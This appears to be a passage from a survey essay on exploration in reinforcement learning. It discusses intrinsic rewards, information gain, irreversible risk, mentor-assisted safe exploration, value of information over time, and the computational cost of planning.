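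This works only if the reward counts information about the coin and not about each result. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a fair die. If the unknown quantity is the number just rolled, every look provides ln 6, or 1.79 nats, of information, no matter how many looks came before. Even information about a lasting fact can be useless, as with the arm in Leike's bandit that could never be the best.

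In larger environments, programs have to estimate information gain, and the estimates can fail in the same way as surprise. An agent can't easily tell whether its predictions are poor because the world is random or because it hasn't learned enough. Hou, An and Du (2025) point out in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that most methods for separating the two need either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data, and noise dominates the agent's exploration until it has that data.

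Hou and colleagues' method rewards improvement in prediction. One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the second network's estimate minus the actual error, so on pure static it should average about zero. The method explored more of a 3D maze than its rivals and earned more reward in Atari games with added noise. Under the theorem's assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is never less than a fixed multiple of the gain. This does not prove the paper's claim that the reward rises and falls with information gain, because a larger gain could still come with a smaller reward.

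### The alarm and the display

Better estimates would not solve everything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines whether agents that maximise intrinsic rewards perfectly gather the best evidence available.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank. Playing makes the display show random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent hears the alarm if it rings, whichever option it chose.

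Inspection provides strictly more evidence. An agent that has inspected the machine could produce a typical display record by tossing coins, but an agent that played with the display can't reconstruct the answer it skipped. Most of the rewards nevertheless favour the display:

| What the agent earns reward for | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Surprise, with discounting | Plays |
| Rarely seen observations, over 64 steps or more | Plays |
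| Influence over its next observations | Plays |
| Information gain, with discounting | Inspects |
| Information gain, without discounting or a fixed end | Either |

The tie in the last row comes from ignoring when the information arrives. In the example, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm. Inspection removes 1 bit immediately. An agent that only listens also removes all 2 bits in the limit, because the longer the silence lasts, the less probable a later alarm becomes, but it can never rule one out at any given moment. Discounting breaks the tie because it gives earlier information more weight.

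Rewarding an agent for changing its beliefs can also go wrong. Viteri and colleagues compare an action that reveals four random bits at once with a series of actions that reveals only three of them, one at a time. If the reward is the total change in the agent's probabilities, the single action earns 1.875 and the series earns 3, because the agent updates its beliefs more often in the series even though it learns less. Information gain ranks them correctly, at 4 bits for the single action and 3 bits for the series.

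### Harm that cannot be undone

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) combined noise with danger in a grid world where agents slid at random on icy squares, sometimes into lava, which ended the attempt. Agents gained some information by learning the odds of each slide, but learning them precisely took many visits to the ice. In the simpler of two simulations, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most but often died. An agent rewarded only for control over its surroundings stayed where it started. An agent given the sum of both rewards made more discoveries per death than the one rewarded for information gain alone.

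Those agents could start again after dying. For an agent with only one life, the price of exploring includes all the reward it might never get to earn. Suppose that in the bandit with a safe and a risky arm, a bad risky arm also breaks the machine with probability $d$. With $n$ rounds left after the first, trying the risky arm changes the expected total by

$$-0.3 + 0.1n - 0.4\,d\,n .$$

In the ten-round game, exploring is no longer worthwhile once $d$ exceeds 1/6. If $d$ is 1/4 or more, exploring isn't worthwhile however long the game is. A longer game normally favours exploration, but here it also increases what the agent can lose.

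Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents whose expected future reward is guaranteed to eventually approach the best possible from their situation at the time, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They also assume that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever.

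Suppose such an agent gives up on a course of action after 100 attempts. Its observations are also consistent with a world in which the 101st attempt would bring maximal reward forever. In that world the agent would stay below the optimum, which breaks the guarantee. It must therefore keep trying every course of action indefinitely in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

If one of those courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the agent's chance of surviving $m$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With a 1% risk per attempt, that is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500. The agent avoids eventual destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since an advanced agent in the real world would normally have these opportunities. The term suits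 an agent that has been confined better than one whose environment was designed to be safe.

The theorem is a stronger objection to the guarantee than to exploration. Even a trapped agent satisfies the guarantee if it does as well as possible from inside the trap. An agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs doesn't have to satisfy the guarantee, and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another has a 50% chance of never giving any reward, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a try at step 100 fails, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is below 1%, and another try would lower the average to less than 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying it and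 never learns whether stopping was right.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment can't work out on its own how to explore safely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which before it chooses. Researchers avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, that the agent already knows enough to avoid disaster, or that it can ask for help.

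Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, explores by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves, while handing over control in about 7% of steps. Its exploration is safe if the mentor is, but when Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still walk into a trap that it has misjudged.

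Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also covers situations the agent has never been in, if what is right in one situation is usually right in similar ones. Its regret per step and its requests for help per step both approach zero as the number of steps, $T$, grows. But the bound on regret weakens quickly as situations vary along more dimensions. With one dimension it grows as $T^{3/4}$, or about 32,000 over a million steps if we ignore constants. With ten dimensions it grows as $T^{21/22}$, or about 530,000, so it guarantees very little.

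*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a pessimistic agent, which believes that a large negative reward is possible even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain and, by its own beliefs, much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over when the agent expects to do badly, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that it won't be the first to cause any sufficiently simple kind of event, so it avoids simple disasters that its mentors never cause. However, with a discount factor of 0.9, the published schedule for random takeovers alone still puts a mentor in control almost a fifth of the time after a million steps.

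Without a mentor, pessimism can keep an agent from learning that it is safe. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) gives an example with a safe action that gives a small reward and an exploratory action that gives none at first but reveals which of two worlds the agent is in. An agent that always plans for the bad world never explores, so if it is in the good one, it never finds out and its regret keeps growing. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a similar drawback in a bandit where some worlds contain a trap. Planning for the worst prevented catastrophes when the other agents had badly underestimated the danger, but it led to substantially more regret than ordinary methods when only 1% of worlds were risky.

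### Worlds that change while the agent watches

An observation can also lose its value because what was observed has since changed. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, give the example of a navy tracking a submarine that moves between $k$ sectors with known probabilities. Each day the navy searches one sector and learns only whether the submarine was there. Only the last day's search counts, and the earlier ones only provide information.

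Suppose first that, before any search, the submarine's position has the same probabilities every day. Starting the search earlier then never lowers the chance of success on the last day, but it soon stops helping much. After $m$ earlier searches, all further ones together can add at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{m}.$$

With ten sectors, 44 searches bring the chance within one percentage point of the best achievable. Further searches can add at most that one point, which limits how much anyone should pay for them if each search has a price.

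Sometimes extra searches stop helping. In one example with four sectors, the chance of success is 40% with no earlier search, 48.9% with one and 50.0% with two, and further searches don't raise it. Shaiderman and Solan prove that once one more search adds nothing, any larger number also adds nothing. But if the four sectors form a ring and the submarine always moves to a neighbouring one, the chance keeps rising towards 50% without reaching it. After one success, the navy knows which two sectors the submarine could be in the next day, but it may search any number of times without a success.

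The result changes if the submarine's starting position is more predictable than usual. Suppose there are two sectors, A and B. A submarine in A stays there with probability 2/3, and one in B moves to A with probability 1/2. On the first day, the submarine is in A with probability 2/3.

| Day of the final search | Earlier observations | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 61.1% |
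| 3 | 2 | 60.2% |
| Much later | Many | 60.0% |

The navy does worse each day even though it knows more. Shaiderman and Solan say that the value of information is negative at every step here. This need not contradict Good's theorem that free information can't hurt, because with each extra day the navy gets another observation but also has to find the submarine later, when its position is less predictable.

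If the final search is on day 2 in both cases, the contradiction disappears. Without the first day's observation, the navy searches A and succeeds 61.1% of the time. The observation doesn't change this chance, because A is at least as good as B whatever the navy saw. The observation is therefore worth nothing, and the whole loss comes from the delay. Shaiderman and Solan prove more generally that, when the date of the final search is fixed, a navy with extra early observations can ignore them and do as well as one that started later.

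The navy in this example should act on the first day if it can choose the date, because it loses something by waiting for observations, even though it gives up nothing to make them.

### Too many plans to compare

An agent that could plan through every possible future belief would account for noise, danger and change to the extent that its beliefs described them correctly, but such planning requires a lot of calculation. With two actions and two possible observations, a three-step plan specifies a first action, a second for each possible observation, and a third for each of the four possible pairs of observations. That makes seven choices between two actions, so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible plans.

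Working backwards from the last step avoids comparing whole plans, because the agent can find the best action after each history separately. But the number of histories also grows exponentially:

| Steps | Possible plans | Histories of actions and observations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 64 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 256 |
| 5 | 2.1 billion | 1,024 |
| 10 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | 1.05 million |
| 20 | a number with over 315,000 digits | 1.1 trillion |

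Viteri and colleagues used the first two rows in an experiment. They chose three-step policies and tested them against all 32,768 four-step plans. With ten actions and ten observations, there are already 10²⁰ possible histories after ten steps.

The count is much smaller when many histories lead to the same belief. In the observe-or-bet game, the player needs to remember only how far one light leads the other, so 20 rounds are easy to solve exactly. Most environments have no such summary. Cohen and colleagues had to approximate even on their small grid. Their agents sampled 1,200 possible futures instead of checking them all, and they looked only six steps ahead, so they placed no value on information that would first become useful on the seventh step.

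It can also be hard to calculate how much information might be worth. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study this problem for a decision maker whose possible situations form a tree and who cannot tell some of them apart. They define the value of information as the expected reward with it divided by the expected reward without it, and take the largest ratio that any non-negative payoffs could produce.

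In their example, a used car is equally likely to be good or a lemon. Suppose the buyer earns 1 for buying a good car or declining a lemon, and 0 otherwise. Without an inspection, either choice earns 0.5 on average. With a perfect inspection, the buyer always earns 1, which is twice as much, and no other payoffs make this ratio larger.

For larger trees, Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether perfect information could be worth at least a given ratio is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one quickly in every case. The corresponding question about memory, how much an agent that forgets could gain by remembering everything it saw and did, is complete for a class called $\Sigma_2^p$. Computer scientists believe this class is harder than NP, because even checking a proposed solution can require ruling out a huge number of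 alternatives. The question about perfect information becomes manageable if only a few situations ever look alike at once.

An agent with a perfect memory that is given the whole tree and its payoffs can work backwards through it in time roughly proportional to its size, so these results don't mean that such an agent faces an NP-complete problem at every step. Berker and colleagues' problem is hard because the payoffs are unknown and someone has to search for the most favourable ones. For an agent planning in a large environment, the main obstacle is that the tree is too big to write down in the first place.

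### Whether an agent needs curiosity

Since exact planning is out of reach, designers have to decide whether to give an agent a separate reward for learning. People and many other animals seem to have a drive to learn. Opponents of building this drive into machines argue that it is a shortcut evolution found, and that a capable agent could get the same benefits by working out when information will help it. An agent can avoid walking in front of a truck without fearing death if it understands that being hit would stop it from finishing its task. Similarly, it can investigate a surprising result without valuing knowledge for its own sake.

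For an agent that can already plan, the equation for the best plan needs no separate term for information. A permanent bonus for seeking information would distort the agent's choices, as when a shop hides known favourites to learn more about its customer. An agent also has no reason to make a discovery if it won't live long enough to use it or can't remember it. A copy of a program has less need to explore if it can learn from the discoveries of thousands of other copies.

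Supporters of a drive ask how an agent would become that capable. In Burda and colleagues' maze, agents given only the distant reward never reached it, so they had nothing to learn from. Norman and Clune's agents had plenty of reward to learn from, but they learned early that exploring lost it. A bonus for new experience gives the agent a reason to gather data before it can tell what the data is for. In a small test on five Atari games where points are rare, Burda and colleagues added a reward for surprise, weighted at a hundredth of the score, and results improved in four.

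Much of the disagreement is therefore about different stages, some of it about agents in training and some about finished agents. A bonus can help during training even if the finished agent would do better without one. Training doesn't always require a bonus, though, since Shen and colleagues' model learned to look things up without one. A bonus that shrinks to zero could in principle suit both stages, but HyperX's bonus didn't in the rooms with traps.

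Watching an agent explore doesn't show whether it has a drive to seek information, because a good planner and a curious agent will often explore in the same way. They should differ when the answer can't affect any later choice and looking slightly reduces the reward. A planner that understands this won't look, but an agent that values information for its own sake may. Some players in Yiu and colleagues' game did look in that situation, but they may have suspected a pattern that would make the information useful.
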